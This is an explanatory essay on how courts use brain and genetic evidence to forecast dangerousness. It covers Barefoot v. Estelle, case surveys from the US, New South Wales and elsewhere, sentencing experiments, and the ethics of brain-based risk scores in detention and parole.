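Courts have to forecast behavior even when researchers can't offer them a calibrated test. American courts have accepted forecasts of dangerousness for decades, mostly as expert opinion. They also hear a growing amount of evidence about defendants' brains and, less often, their genes. Defense lawyers usually introduce this evidence to explain a past crime and ask for a shorter sentence. Prosecutors could use it to argue that a defendant with a damaged brain will offend again, but surveys of cases suggest they rarely do.

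### Decisions that depend on a forecast

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) describes the Texas law under which a jury sentenced Thomas Barefoot to death for killing a police officer. After convicting him, the jurors had to decide whether he had killed deliberately and whether there was "a probability" that he would commit violent crimes that would pose a continuing threat to society. If they answered yes to both questions, the sentence was death. The state had to prove each point beyond a reasonable doubt, but the statute did not say how high the probability had to be. It left open, for example, how a juror should answer if the state had proved beyond a reasonable doubt that Barefoot had a 20 percent chance of being violent again.

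The opinion quotes *Jurek v. Texas* (1976), in which three justices pointed out that judges also predict behavior when they grant bail or choose a sentence, and parole authorities do so when they release prisoners. Civil commitment depends on prediction too, because the Court held in *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975) that a state can't confine a mental patient against his will if he isn't dangerous.

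Some American states detain sex offenders after their sentences end, and the Australian state of New South Wales has a similar law that also covers violent offenders. Alimardani (2023), in *An empirical study of the use of neuroscience in sentencing*, explains that the state's Supreme Court can keep an offender in custody after his sentence if it is satisfied "to a high degree of probability" that he poses an unacceptable risk of another serious offense. The high probability applies to the judgment that the risk is unacceptable, not to the offense itself. A judge who is very confident that a 15 percent risk of a serious assault is unacceptable could therefore detain a man who would probably not have committed one.

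### What the Supreme Court accepted in Barefoot's case

Barefoot's lawyers argued that psychiatrists can't predict dangerousness reliably enough to testify about it. Six of the nine justices rejected his appeal, though one agreed only with the result. Justice Byron White wrote for the majority that excluding such testimony would be somewhat like asking the Court to "disinvent the wheel". He reasoned that if ordinary jurors may decide whether a man is dangerous, it makes little sense to stop psychiatrists from giving an opinion. He also expected opposing experts and cross-examination to expose bad predictions.

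The comparison with ordinary jurors leaves out incremental validity. Jurors can form their own view from the defendant's record, so a psychiatrist's opinion is useful only if it improves on theirs. The federal trial court that reviewed the case found that psychiatric predictions are much more accurate for people who have repeatedly been violent. If so, much of that accuracy may come from the record, which jurors could read themselves.

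White's reliance on opposing experts also assumed that the defense would have one. Barefoot's lawyers called no expert at the sentencing hearing to contradict the two psychiatrists. Texas law provided $500 for a poor defendant's investigation and expert testimony. In testimony the jurors never heard, a psychiatrist said at a later federal hearing that his hospital would throw a doctor off its staff for arrogance if the doctor claimed to be "100% sure" without examining the patient.

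Psychiatrists' predictions of violence can still be useful at the error rate the American Psychiatric Association gave the Court, two wrong in three. If 10 percent of a group will be violent and a psychiatrist's warnings are right a third of the time, the people he warns about have more than three times the average risk. But that error rate doesn't justify saying "100% sure", and a juror who hears that a man is certain to kill can't easily convert that into a one-in-three chance.

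Perlin (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, calls the ruling the Court's most roundly criticized criminal procedure decision in modern history. It matters for neuroprediction because it set the constitutional standard very low. If a jury in a death penalty case can hear an expert's opinion about a man the expert has never met, it is hard to see why the Constitution would exclude a forecast based on a scan. Ordinary rules of evidence can be stricter, as the majority acknowledged, but they tend to be loose at sentencing. According to *The United Nations convention on the rights of persons with disabilities, neuroscience*, the federal guidelines admit information with "sufficient indicia of reliability to support its probable accuracy", and the standard is similar in capital cases and most state cases.

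### How often lawyers raise brain evidence

In the best-known American count, Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, and 20 students found more than 1,500 opinions from 2005 to 2012 in which an appellate judge mentioned a defendant's use of neurological or genetic evidence, according to Scientific American's *My Brain Made Me Pull the Trigger*. Farahany's *Neuroscience and behavioral genetics in US criminal law* (2016) reports that defendants increasingly use this evidence to challenge their competency to stand trial, to argue that their trial lawyers were ineffective, and to seek a lighter punishment.

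*The effect of neuroscientific evidence on sentencing* (2022) puts the number of such opinions at about 100 in 2005 and as many as 300 in 2012. It also cites an estimate that 20 percent of defendants who use neuroscience get a favorable outcome. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the rate for similar defendants who don't use neuroscience. About 40 percent of the cases that invoked neuroscience were capital murder cases, according to Pacific Standard's *How Courts Use Neuroscience*, which summarizes a report by a US presidential commission on bioethics.

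These surveys usually count psychological tests, medical records and expert opinions about brain damage as "neuroscience," and the evidence is seldom a brain scan. *Forensic Value of Genetic Variants Associated with Anti-Social Behavior* reports that defendants had a neuroradiological examination in only about 15 percent of the American opinions that discussed neurobiological evidence.

#### Arguments about future danger

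Deborah Denno, a law professor at Fordham University, has studied a much longer period. In 2022 she reported 8,358 American criminal cases with neuroscientific evidence between 1900 and 2020. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Academic Chapter Examines the Use of Neuroscience Evidence in Brain Injury Cases* (2026) summarizes newer results from her research, which cover 7,776 defendants over the same period. Nearly half of them faced the death penalty. The summary describes all 7,776 as brain injury cases, but this must be a mistake, because it also reports that only 7.73 percent, or about 600 defendants, raised a brain injury.

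In 26 of the brain injury cases, or about 4 percent, prosecutors argued that the defendant would be dangerous. They explicitly linked the danger to the injury in 17 of the 26 (65 percent) and to a different neurological or psychological condition in the rest. Prosecutors therefore used a brain injury as evidence of future danger against roughly 3 percent of the defendants who had raised one.

Alimardani read every New South Wales sentencing decision he could find up to 2016 in which a court discussed neuroscientific evidence about the offender. The decisions covered 340 offenders, and for each one he recorded whether the evidence supported a shorter sentence, a longer one, or both.

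| What the evidence supported | Offenders with a brain scan | All offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Only a shorter sentence | 23 | 128 |
| Only a longer sentence | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 18 |
| Neither, or unclear | 38 | 193 |
| Total | 64 | 340 |

The evidence counted against the offender in some way in 19 of the 340 cases, or about 6 percent. A similar Dutch survey, cited by Alimardani, found that neuroscientific evidence was explicitly discussed in relation to future offending in 15 of 231 cases, also about 6 percent. The three surveys used different definitions, but in all of them it was uncommon for brain evidence to be used to argue that an offender would be dangerous in the future.

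Alimardani did all the coding himself, and no second reader checked it. He cautions that how much the brain evidence changed any sentence can't be determined from the judgments. Judges usually discuss it together with psychiatric reports and family testimony that support the same conclusion.

#### Differences between countries

Within the overall pattern, courts differ in how they interpret brain damage. According to the Center's summary of Denno's work, Slovenian courts treated it almost entirely as a reason for leniency and treatment. A Canadian survey found that it could count both for and against a defendant, partly because judges presumed that brain injuries were permanent and partly because the system had few suitable treatment programs. A judge who can send a defendant to a good program has less reason to lengthen the sentence because of the damage.

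Denno ranks England and Wales among the harsher jurisdictions because prosecutors there introduce neuroscientific evidence more often than defendants do. But Catley and Claydon, who carried out the English survey, found that prosecutors mostly used it to establish a victim's injuries or the cause of death. Such evidence doesn't show whether the defendant will reoffend, so the English figures are weak evidence that prosecutors use information about defendants' brains against them.

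#### Evidence that lawyers keep back

These counts include only evidence presented in court, and defense lawyers can often choose not to present it. In *Sumpton v The Queen* (2016), a man convicted of murder and arson appealed because his earlier lawyers had not submitted a psychiatrist's report. The report described a high probability of alcohol-related brain damage, which might have reduced his blame, but it also warned that he might reoffend if he didn't stop drinking. The appeal court thought this warning was one of the main reasons the lawyers had held the report back, and dismissed the appeal.

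Nobody knows how many harmful reports lawyers withhold. In the New South Wales data, they would have had to withhold more than 100 for harmful evidence to be as common as evidence that only helped the offender. That seems a lot for a sample of 340, though it isn't impossible.

Denno concludes that the risk is too low to justify withholding evidence of a brain injury, even if the injury seems permanent. The numbers support her on average, but a lawyer with a report like Sumpton's still has to consider what that report says. In the United States, a lawyer who leaves out brain evidence may have failed the client. In *United States v. Runyon*, a death penalty case, prosecutors argued that evidence of the defendant's brain injury was weak and "double-edged". A federal appeals court revived his claim that his trial lawyers had been ineffective, and agreed that they should have introduced key evidence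 of the injury.

### Cases in which brain damage affected the forecast

In *R v McCann* (2012), a New South Wales court sentenced McCann for manslaughter after he strangled another man with a nylon rope during a struggle. CT and MRI scans showed frontal lobe abnormalities and brain shrinkage. Three psychiatrists thought the damage made him more likely to act impulsively and misread events. The judge gave less weight to retribution and deterring other people, which favored a shorter sentence. But he also found that the "irreversible condition of the frontal lobes" raised the risk of reoffending. The psychiatrists disagreed about how dangerous McCann was, and the judge decided that the risk of violence after release was high.

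In the same year, another judge of that court sentenced a murderer named Goodridge, whose MRI scan also showed a shrunken brain, along with damage to the white matter. Goodridge had dementia and could not remember the crime or why he was in prison. A psychiatrist thought he would live no more than six or seven years if his mind kept declining. The judge accepted that Goodridge's brain damage had made him prone to aggression when drunk, but found that he was no longer a danger to the community.

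Brain shrinkage was therefore part of the argument for danger in one case and for safety in the other. Both judges may have been right, since a man with severe dementia can do much less harm than a fitter man with poor impulse control. Each judge relied on the scan together with the man's age, health and history, and on a doctor's view of how these fitted together. Alimardani's accounts include no figure for how often men with similar scans go on to be violent.

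A brain injury can lower a court's estimate of risk even when it has nothing to do with the crime. Caleb O'Connor suffered a major brain injury in custody, about a week after a jury found him guilty of sexual assault and of trying to choke his victim. It left him with memory loss and a changed personality. He still had a criminal record, an antisocial personality and poor sexual self-control, but the judge decided that the public now needed less protection from him. Researchers usually describe frontal damage as a cause of disinhibition, so another judge could have taken a change in personality as a sign that the public needed more protection.

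The case in which brain evidence counted only against the offender, *Ngati v The Queen* (2014), involved no scan. Ngati had committed two violent armed robberies to pay for drugs, and testing put his IQ between 52 and 66. The judges found that his low intelligence had not caused the crimes, because he had planned them and knew they were wrong. Hoping to reduce his blame, his lawyer cited a psychologist's statement that low intelligence could make him more likely to return to drugs and crime under stress. The appeal court interpreted this as evidence that he might reoffend, which supported keeping him in prison.

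#### A limit on how far danger can raise a sentence

Australian courts limit the harm that evidence of a brain abnormality can do to a defendant at sentencing. The rule comes from two cases about a man named Veen, who was twice convicted of manslaughter. Both times, the courts accepted that his brain damage reduced his blame but also made him a grave danger if released. In the second case, in 1988, the High Court said that these two effects might balance out, but that a judge could not use the danger to impose a heavier penalty than Veen would have received without the abnormality.

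The rule helps explain why brain evidence so rarely lengthens a sentence in New South Wales. Reduced blame can bring a sentence below the usual range for a crime, while the risk of reoffending can only move it within that range. In *Carroll v The Queen* (2012), Carroll had slashed a man with a knife, and the first court did not consider that Carroll's head injuries might have contributed. The appeal court took this into account, along with other factors, and cut his sentence from eight years and three months to six years.

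In Barefoot's case, by contrast, Texas law required a death sentence if the jury answered yes to two questions, one of which was about future violence. A brain scan that made a man look permanently dangerous could therefore do far more harm there than in Sydney. Denno cites an American capital case, *People v. Buss*, in which the prosecution emphasized that the defendant's brain injury was intractable. The Australian figures don't show how a jury asked about future violence would respond to such evidence. Denno's American figures are more relevant, but they count how often prosecutors made the argument, not how often it worked.

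Under New South Wales law, offenders considered dangerous can be kept in custody after their sentences end. Alimardani advises defense lawyers to consider this before submitting evidence of brain damage, because a report that shortens a sentence might later help the state argue for detention.

### Genetic evidence and the MAOA gene

In the 1960s and 1970s, some researchers thought men with an extra Y chromosome were more prone to violence. Others later discredited the theory because it relied on biased assumptions and flawed methods, according to *Ethical issues in the use of genetic predictions of aggressive behavior* (2025).

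A more promising result came in 1993 from a Dutch family in which several men had mild cognitive impairments and were impulsively aggressive. They had a mutation that switched off monoamine oxidase A (MAOA), an enzyme that helps regulate the chemicals nerve cells use to signal each other. The gene is on the X chromosome, so men have no second copy to make up for a faulty one.

The Dutch mutation is far too rare to be relevant to most defendants. Later research focused on common variants of the gene that reduce the enzyme's activity without eliminating it, and these seemed to matter mainly in men who had been maltreated as children. *Impact of Behavioral Genetic Evidence on the Adjudication of Criminal Behavior* (2014) describes the relationship among gene variants, early childhood experiences and criminal behavior as modest, and the research as still at an early stage.

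A gene that matters mainly after childhood maltreatment has limited value for prediction. An assessor would first need to know whether the person was maltreated, which a good interview or a social services file can show without a DNA test. Among maltreated men, a gene with a modest effect won't distinguish well between those who become violent and those who don't. Many men who carry a common variant also never hurt anyone.

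Courts seem to have treated genetic evidence as a reason for mercy rather than a way to predict behavior. *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* (2019) cites a survey by Denno of cases with behavioral genetic evidence, in which only defense lawyers introduced it. She found no case in which a prosecutor used it to argue that a defendant would be dangerous. One reason may be that a defense lawyer only has to suggest that a defendant's genes are a reason not to execute him, while a prosecutor would have to show that they predict what he will do. In Neuroscience News' *My Genes Made Me Do It*, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum says courts will probably use genetic data less until there is better evidence, including about how genetic explanations relate to legal responsibility.

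### Experiments on sentencing

Researchers can test how brain evidence affects sentencing by giving many judges the same case and changing only that evidence. Surveys of cases can't show what sentence a judge would have given without it.

Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012), in *The double-edged sword*, gave 181 American state trial judges a hypothetical case based on a real one. According to The Scientist's *Science in the Courtroom*, the offender in the case, Jonathan Donahue, went to rob a Burger King and beat the manager badly enough to cause brain damage. Donahue later had a king's crown tattooed on his back, apparently to celebrate. A psychiatrist testified that he was a psychopath. Some judges also read expert testimony about a biological cause of his psychopathy.

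The judges who read about the biological cause gave an average sentence of 12.83 years, compared with 13.93 years for the others. They also saw Donahue's psychopathy as less of a reason to increase the sentence. The difference of about 13 months, or 8 percent, is statistically significant but small next to the harm that the diagnosis itself might do. The comparison doesn't measure that harm, because all the judges knew that he was a psychopath.

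Evidence that a crime had a biological cause can affect a judge's sentence in two ways. The defendant seems less to blame if his brain or genes made it harder for him to control himself or feel empathy. But a biological cause may also seem permanent, which makes him look more likely to reoffend. The average sentence shows only the net effect. A judge who cuts three years for reduced blame and adds two for danger gives the same sentence as a judge who cuts one year for reduced blame and never considers danger.

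Allen, Vold and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments*, tried to separate these motives. According to Criminal Legal News, volunteers read about an offender with an impulse control disorder and divided his sentence between prison and involuntary hospitalization. Some read that an abnormal brain scan showed the cause, others that the disorder was psychological. The researchers also varied whether they described the disorder as treatable. Evidence of a psychological disorder alone shortened the prison term by a third, compared with the term for an offender who had no disorder.

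The hospital option lets a volunteer excuse a man and still lock him up. An experiment that measured only prison time would count this as pure leniency. Sentence length is also an incomplete measure in Germany, where courts can order confinement in a forensic psychiatric hospital. *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* reports that German studies found no shorter sentences after neurobiological evidence, and that one of them, by Fuss and colleagues, found more orders for psychiatric confinement. A defendant might well prefer a fixed prison term to a hospital stay whose end depends on another forecast of his dangerousness.

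The effect also depends on who decides the sentence. *The effect of neuroscientific evidence on sentencing* found that the effect varied with what people thought prison was for. This makes sense, because someone who wants punishment to match blame should respond to the defendant's reduced control, while someone who mainly wants to protect the public may respond to the continuing risk. *A jury of scientists* (2022) found that people with formal education in the biological and behavioral sciences were less likely to choose punitive sentences. A defendant's chances may therefore depend at least as much on the judge as on the scan.

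*Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, a review by Aono, Yaffe and Kober (2019), reports that most effects in experiments have been mitigating, which agrees with the case surveys. But answers to a questionnaire don't send anyone to prison or get anyone hurt. A real judge who releases a man early may have to explain the decision if the man kills someone, which could make danger weigh more heavily in court than in an experiment.

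### Proposals to add brain scans to risk assessment

In nearly all the cases above, an expert examined one defendant and reasoned from his brain damage to his behavior. Neuroprediction would instead give the court a probability based on the later arrests of other prisoners.

Kiehl's group at the University of New Mexico has proposed adding brain measures to existing risk assessments. The Marshall Project's *A Dangerous Brain* (2018) describes the proposal, which rests mainly on the 2013 study of error-monitoring activity and the study of brain age. Kiehl said that neither brain imaging nor a pen-and-paper assessment can predict with complete accuracy what an offender will do. The fact that both are imperfect doesn't show that using them together is better than using the pen-and-paper assessment alone.

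The article makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. It says the researchers tested the brain age algorithm on "an entirely different population", but they had used the same men's rearrests to choose the brain components. It also reports that low activity in one brain region seemed more predictive than the factors in ordinary risk assessments, although the 2013 study never compared the scan with a standard tool. A judge who learned about neuroprediction from an article like this would probably overestimate how well it works.

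Legal scholars and philosophers disagree about whether courts should use brain measures to predict reoffending. Thomas Nadelhoffer, who popularized the word "neuroprediction", thought in 2018 that the science was reliable enough to combine with other risk assessments, and that the main obstacle was defense lawyers who feared branding their clients as biologically prone to crime. Francis Shen, a law and neuroscience scholar at Harvard, said it was "not ready for prime time" because people overstate how well biological measures predict behavior. Morris Hoffman, a Colorado judge, worried that judges would rely too much on statistical tools "because they are shiny and new". The 2013 finding did not hold up in later New Mexico prisoners, which supports Shen's view.

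According to The Marshall Project, no court or parole board had admitted a neuroprediction of this kind as of August 2018, though one may have since. The case surveys instead describe injuries, test scores and medical opinions that lawyers introduced in individual cases.

Federica Coppola, a legal scholar at Columbia University, has suggested using a defendant's brain profile to design an alternative sentence, such as training in empathy or self-control for a young offender. This would not require a forecast of rearrest, but the scan would have to show which training would help the defendant. A wrong match would waste some of the young person's time without adding years to a sentence.

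Brain evidence in court has mostly been mitigating, but that record would be a poor guide to the effects of a brain-based risk score if courts adopted one. Defense lawyers have been able to introduce a scan when it helped and often to leave it out when it didn't. A routine risk assessment would cover every offender, including those whose lawyers would have withheld the result. Alimardani expects that if predictive models improve, experts will start to include them in their reports, and that courts might then find more often that brain evidence favors a harsher sentence.

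## Arguments over brain-based risk scores in detention and parole

No published brain-based risk score has held up in new prisoners, so most of the debate over whether parole boards should use one concerns a tool that doesn't exist yet. The debate is still worth having, because some objections would apply however accurate the score became, and others determine how accurate it would have to be.

### The case for scanning

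Boards have to judge risk with or without brain data, and they often judge it badly. According to *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice*, current tools are usually right when they rate someone as low-risk, but roughly half of those they rate as high-risk don't go on to reoffend. Many of them stay locked up for no benefit. If a scan could correct some of these mistakes, a board that refused to use it would detain more harmless people and release more dangerous ones. For this reason Glenn and Raine, in *Neurocriminology*, suggest that ignoring brain data could itself be ethically questionable if the data reliably improve the forecasts.

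A scan might also be harder to fake than an interview, because a prisoner can rehearse remorse but can't choose how much gray matter he has. This advantage is limited, since he can still stop trying during the go/no-go task or ruin the scan by moving his head. Assessors also check what prisoners tell them against their files, so a scan would help only if a prisoner could deceive the interviewer and his file didn't expose the lie.

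The most attractive argument for brain-based risk scores is that brains change. A criminal record never gets shorter, so a tool that relies on it can't give a man much credit for having changed. If a brain measure improved with treatment, a parole board could use it as evidence that he was safer than his record suggests. Glenn and Raine describe a 40-year-old schoolteacher, whom they call Michael, who had no history of deviant behavior until he became aggressive, took pornography to school and got into bed with his young stepdaughter. He had a tumor in the orbitofrontal region, and his behavior returned to normal after surgeons removed it. A risk assessment without a scan would have missed the tumor.

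Few prisoners have a tumor that explains their crimes. For the rest, using a brain measure to argue that risk has fallen requires evidence that risk falls when the measure improves. The rearrest studies scanned each person only once, so they can't show this.

Nadelhoffer and colleagues defend neuroprediction more broadly. They argue that nearly every moral objection to it is really an objection to predicting dangerousness at all, so someone who accepts risk checklists should welcome a scan that improves them. Their argument mostly holds for objections about punishment and probability, but it is weaker for consent, privacy and unequal errors, where using brain measures does make a difference.

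### Detaining people for crimes they haven't committed

Many people think the state should punish a person only for what he has done. On this basis, Monahan argues that past crime is the only risk factor for violence that should affect a criminal sentence, because it is the only scientifically valid one that clearly bears on blame. Under this rule, courts could not lengthen a sentence because of a brain scan, or because the person is young, male, or addicted to drugs. The objection therefore applies to most risk assessment and gives no reason to prefer a checklist to a scan.

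The objection that risk scores can keep people confined for longer than they deserve is weaker for parole than for detention after a sentence ends. A prisoner who is refused parole serves more of the sentence a court has already imposed for his crime, so if that sentence was fair, he doesn't serve more than he deserves. Someone detained after his sentence ends has already served everything he owed. States that do this describe it as protecting the public, not as punishment.

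One defense of this kind of detention compares it to quarantine, in which a state isolates infected people who have done nothing wrong. The comparison gives only limited support, because quarantine usually lasts days or weeks and a test can show when it should end. A detained man may wait years, and the only evidence that he is now safe is another forecast. If the state is holding him for other people's benefit, it should also house him somewhere better than a prison cell and give him frequent chances to show that he has changed.

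Nadelhoffer and colleagues think that brain measures partly answer the complaint that statistical tools judge people as members of groups, because a scan gives information about the person's own brain. But a date of birth is also information about the person, and turning either into a risk estimate requires comparing the person with others who had similar scans or ages and seeing how many reoffended. Haveman and colleagues call this the group-to-individual problem and acknowledge that existing tools share it.

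### Consent and compelled scanning

A parole board can calculate a risk score from a prisoner's file without his cooperation, but a brain scan requires him to lie still in a machine, and measuring his error-monitoring activity also requires him to do a task properly. Physical force would therefore rarely produce usable measurements, but pressure to cooperate might. This raises the question of what should happen to a prisoner who refuses.

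Haveman and colleagues put questions like this to 16 people in the Netherlands, in two two-hour focus groups and one interview. Four were academics, four were clinicians, three were ethicists, three had a more legal-ethical background, and two were "experts by experience", who drew on their own lives instead of professional training. The academics, practitioners and experts by experience all agreed that nobody should scan a person for risk assessment without consent. One practitioner said that if a patient refused, the clinic would respect his decision but tell him that he could not leave until an expert had assessed how dangerous he was.

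That patient loses little by refusing the scan if he can have an ordinary interview and a checklist instead, but his consent doesn't mean much if the scan is his only way to be released. One of the experts by experience estimated that people's fear of the results being used against them is greater than the hope the technology brings.

Voluntary consent is harder to secure from young people. Kip, Scholten and Meynen (2025), in *Exploring the Frontiers of Technology in Forensic Psychiatric Youth Care*, discuss patients who are typically between 12 and 23 and whose treatment is often part of a sentence. Their therapists control decisions about leave and discharge, so a patient may feel unable to refuse something even when he is formally free to. Parents must sometimes consent for a younger patient, and so accept a risk that falls on him.

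Kip and colleagues advise therapists to make clear that a patient's choice about whether to use a new technology won't affect decisions about his progress. This is good advice for a virtual-reality exercise or a wristband that measures heart rate, but it can't work for a risk score, which is meant to affect decisions about release. An honest consent form would have to tell the patient that the result might keep him locked up for longer.

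If a parole board promised to use scans only to help prisoners, refusing one would look suspicious, because people might assume the prisoner had something to hide. Hardly anyone knows what his own scan would show, so that assumption would usually be wrong, and a refusal would be weak evidence of his risk. A rule could forbid boards from holding a refusal against a prisoner, but it would be hard to tell whether they obeyed it.

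Under American law, a convict might be able to refuse a psychiatric interview but not a structural brain scan, even though the scan might reveal more about him. In *Estelle v. Smith* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not use a psychiatrist's interview at a death penalty hearing when nobody had warned the defendant that he could stay silent. But in *Schmerber v. California* (1966), it allowed a compelled blood test because the Fifth Amendment protects people from being forced to testify against themselves, and blood isn't testimony. A structural scan is more like a blood test than an interview.

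The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, may not do much to protect someone in detention or prison from a brain scan. Taking blood counts as a search, but people in custody have less protection than others, and lower courts have let prisons collect inmates' DNA without showing probable cause. When Nadelhoffer and colleagues reviewed the case law, the Supreme Court had never considered brain imaging in sentencing, commitment or the detention of sex offenders, and they called their own reading of the law an educated guess.

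Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, including the right to make decisions about one's own body, but it allows governments to interfere when this is necessary to prevent crime. Haveman and colleagues conclude that a state could more easily justify interfering with a prisoner's body than with his mind. Lawyers could dispute whether a brain scan used to assess risk interferes only with the body.

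### Keeping the scans

People in the Dutch focus groups worried more about what a scan might reveal later than about what it reveals today. A hospital could store an image that seems harmless, and ten years later someone with better software could learn much more from it. Stored DNA raises the same problem because a laboratory can reanalyze it with newer methods. A checklist score doesn't, because a rating of 1 for impulsiveness will never contain more information than it does now. Haveman and colleagues think neural data, like DNA, should count as sensitive personal information.

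One academic in the groups questioned why people are so hesitant about scans, noting that Dutch police may take a driver's blood after an accident and take fingerprints by force, and that expert reports for criminal courts cover a person's entire life. This is a fair point, since a stranger would learn more about a man from a file describing his childhood, marriage and drug use than from the volume of his temporal pole. The comparison also supports protecting those files better.

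A prison could limit misuse of brain images by deleting each one after calculating the score, but defense experts would then be unable to check the calculation, and researchers would lose data they need to test the method. It might be better to keep the images under a court's control and forbid any other use. The ban would most obviously apply to insurers and employers, which *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* names as parties that might want the data. Clinicians in the focus groups doubted that current systems were robust enough to protect it.

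### Stigma and the belief that biology is fate

People hoped to find the biological roots of crime long before brain scanners existed. Pustilnik's *Violence on the Brain* questions whether a criminally "violent brain" exists and places the latest hopes in a long history within criminal law. That history includes the discredited theory that an extra Y chromosome predisposes men to crime. Such a history is a good reason to demand strong evidence for a new measure, but it doesn't show that the measure will fail.

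Another concern is that a brain score could become self-fulfilling. One Dutch academic imagined an offender concluding, "I am my brain. My brain does that", and no longer trying to change. The evidence usually offered for this comes from genetics. Stanford researchers found that telling people they had a genetic tendency toward obesity or poor exercise capacity changed how their bodies responded to a meal or to exercise. Those short-term physical responses are weak evidence of how a brain score would affect someone's behavior over years. A man who hears that his brain reacts weakly to his own mistakes might instead take a treatment program more seriously.

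Existing methods also label people, and "psychopath" is a very damaging label. Haveman and colleagues argue that more accurate assessments should reduce stigma because fewer people would be mislabeled. This holds for false positives, but greater accuracy doesn't help someone who is correctly labeled high-risk and then can't find a job.

A brain finding may also sound more specific than it is. Changes in the ACC also occur in depression, anxiety and addiction, so low activity there isn't specific to criminality. Haveman and colleagues think brain data need especially careful explanation in court, because people see neuroscience as a hard science and because brain data are further removed from behavior than a criminal record is.

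Participants in the focus groups talked more about human dignity than about stigma, which the researchers had expected to dominate. The experts by experience in particular feared that staff would see a risk profile instead of a person. An academic argued that brain results must come with some prospect of change or treatment, because otherwise they put the patient on a hopeless path that helps nobody.

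### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

*Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* suggests that brain images could make risk assessment less biased, because police officers' prejudices don't affect a scan. That may be true of the images, but the model must also learn which images go with rearrest, and prejudice can affect who is arrested. Any tool trained on police records has this problem, whether or not it uses brain scans.

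Even with perfect arrest records, the same brain reading can mean opposite things in different groups, as ACC activity seemed to in the New Mexico men and women. Researchers could build a separate model for each group, but they would need enough people from each, and small minorities would probably wait longest for theirs.

Some people can't be assessed with MRI because they have certain metal implants or can't lie still enough for usable images. A parole board would have to assess them in some other way, so two people with identical histories could face different tests.

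One focus-group participant said that fairness would require scanning everyone, not only offenders, and one of the experts by experience added that the consequences would then have to apply to everyone too. Few people would accept this for themselves. Glenn and Raine also worry about extending prediction to the general public, where false positives could lead to serious violations of civil liberties. Violence is rarer in the general public than among prisoners, so a larger share of the warnings would be false.

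### How accurate a score must be for each use

*Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* asks whether an AUC of 0.70, which is typical of current tools, is good enough, or whether the law should insist on 0.80 or 0.90, and calls this a normative choice. It is, but no single figure could be right for every use. Let *p* be the chance that a person will be violent, *b* the good done by acting on a correct warning, and *c* the harm done by acting on a false one. Acting on the warning does more good than harm on average if

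*p × b > (1 − p) × c*, which means *p > c / (b + c)*

The test described earlier has 75 percent sensitivity and specificity. In a group where 5 percent will be violent, people it flags have a 14 percent chance of violence, compared with 1.7 percent for people it clears.

| Use of the test | Result per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| Detain everyone it flags after their sentences end | 275 detained, about 238 of them wrongly |
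| Release everyone it clears early | 725 released, about 13 of whom will be violent |
| Offer treatment to everyone it flags | 275 offers, about 38 to people who would otherwise be violent |
| Research only | No decision about anyone |

If wrongly detaining a man is as bad as the violence that detaining the right man would prevent, a warning must be right at least half the time to justify detention. If the violence is five times as bad, the warning must be right at least about 17 percent of the time, so one with a 14 percent chance of being right still falls short. The same test could meet that threshold in a group with much more violence, such as the high-risk young men from New Mexico. A law that set only a minimum accuracy for the test would not account for how common violence is in the group being tested.

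The risk threshold for offering treatment is lower. If a wasted place on a voluntary program does a tenth as much harm as a well-used place does good, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. People the test flags are above it, but the group as a whole, at 5 percent, is below it. A mediocre test is useful here because it changes who should be offered a place.

Early release is harder to judge because mistakes harm victims. If a board granted early release only to men whose chance of violence was below 3 percent, nobody in this group would qualify without the test, and 725 people would qualify with it. That limit is much stricter than the 17 or 50 percent for detention after a sentence. The difference can be consistent, because a man still serving his sentence has a weaker claim to freedom than one who has finished it.

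Using brain scans only to grant early release can still harm prisoners, depending on what would have happened without the scans. If a prison releases a fixed number of people each year, each person released because of a good scan takes a place from someone else. And once early release becomes normal for people with good scans, serving the full sentence becomes the penalty for a bad one. In *Neuroprediction in Forensic Contexts*, Gaudet and Kiehl, who hope to use these measures, list stigma, self-fulfilling prophecies and eugenics among the risks. They also quote Gkotsi and Gasser's warning against using neuroscience to take away more liberty under the pretext of treatment.

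### Using brain measures to choose treatment

The Dutch focus groups liked treatment best among the possible uses. The same behavior can arise in different ways, and one practitioner thought brain research could help explain it and therefore treat it. A little evidence supports this. Glenn and Raine describe a review of ten studies of cognitive-behavioral therapy for antisocial people. Heart rate, hormone levels, tests of impulsivity and other measures, most of which don't need a scanner, were related to progress in treatment. Glenn and Raine call the findings provisional.

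The treatments a scan might point to are also at an early stage. Transcranial direct current stimulation, which sends a weak current through the scalp, reduced aggression in a Dutch forensic study, but the patients reported the aggression themselves. According to Kip and colleagues, a randomized trial in adolescents with ADHD found that adding neurofeedback, in which patients learn to control their own brain signals, worked no better than ordinary treatment alone. Identifying a patient's brain profile doesn't help the patient if no treatment works for that profile. People in the focus groups agreed that, for now, clinics should offer brain stimulation only to volunteers.

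The stakes are even higher when childhood measures are used to predict crime. Glenn and Raine cite a study in which children who showed poor fear conditioning at age 3 were more likely to have a criminal conviction at 23. A parent who learned their child's result would have to live with the prediction for 20 years, and it would be wrong about many children. Kip and colleagues add that clinics often have no clear guidelines on whether parents or therapists may see a young patient's data.

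Some kinds of help don't require predicting which individuals will offend. In a randomized trial that Glenn and Raine describe, nurses visited low-income mothers during pregnancy and after the birth, and the children had 63 percent fewer convictions by age 15. Another program gave children aged 3 to 5 better nutrition, more exercise and more mental stimulation, and reduced offending at age 23 by about 35 percent. Both results need to be replicated. But offering a program to a whole neighborhood avoids labeling any child a future criminal, and families that didn't need the help lose almost nothing by getting it.

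### What the Dutch study recommends

Haveman and colleagues found that participants in their groups were cautiously optimistic. Nobody knew how much brain measures would add to existing tools, and guesses ranged from almost nothing to 10 or 15 percent. The researchers cite gains of 5 to 20 percent, partly from the Swedish study of 44 patients, which is too small to support a figure. One academic said that impulsivity and stress tolerance show up in behavior, so measuring them doesn't require such sophisticated equipment.

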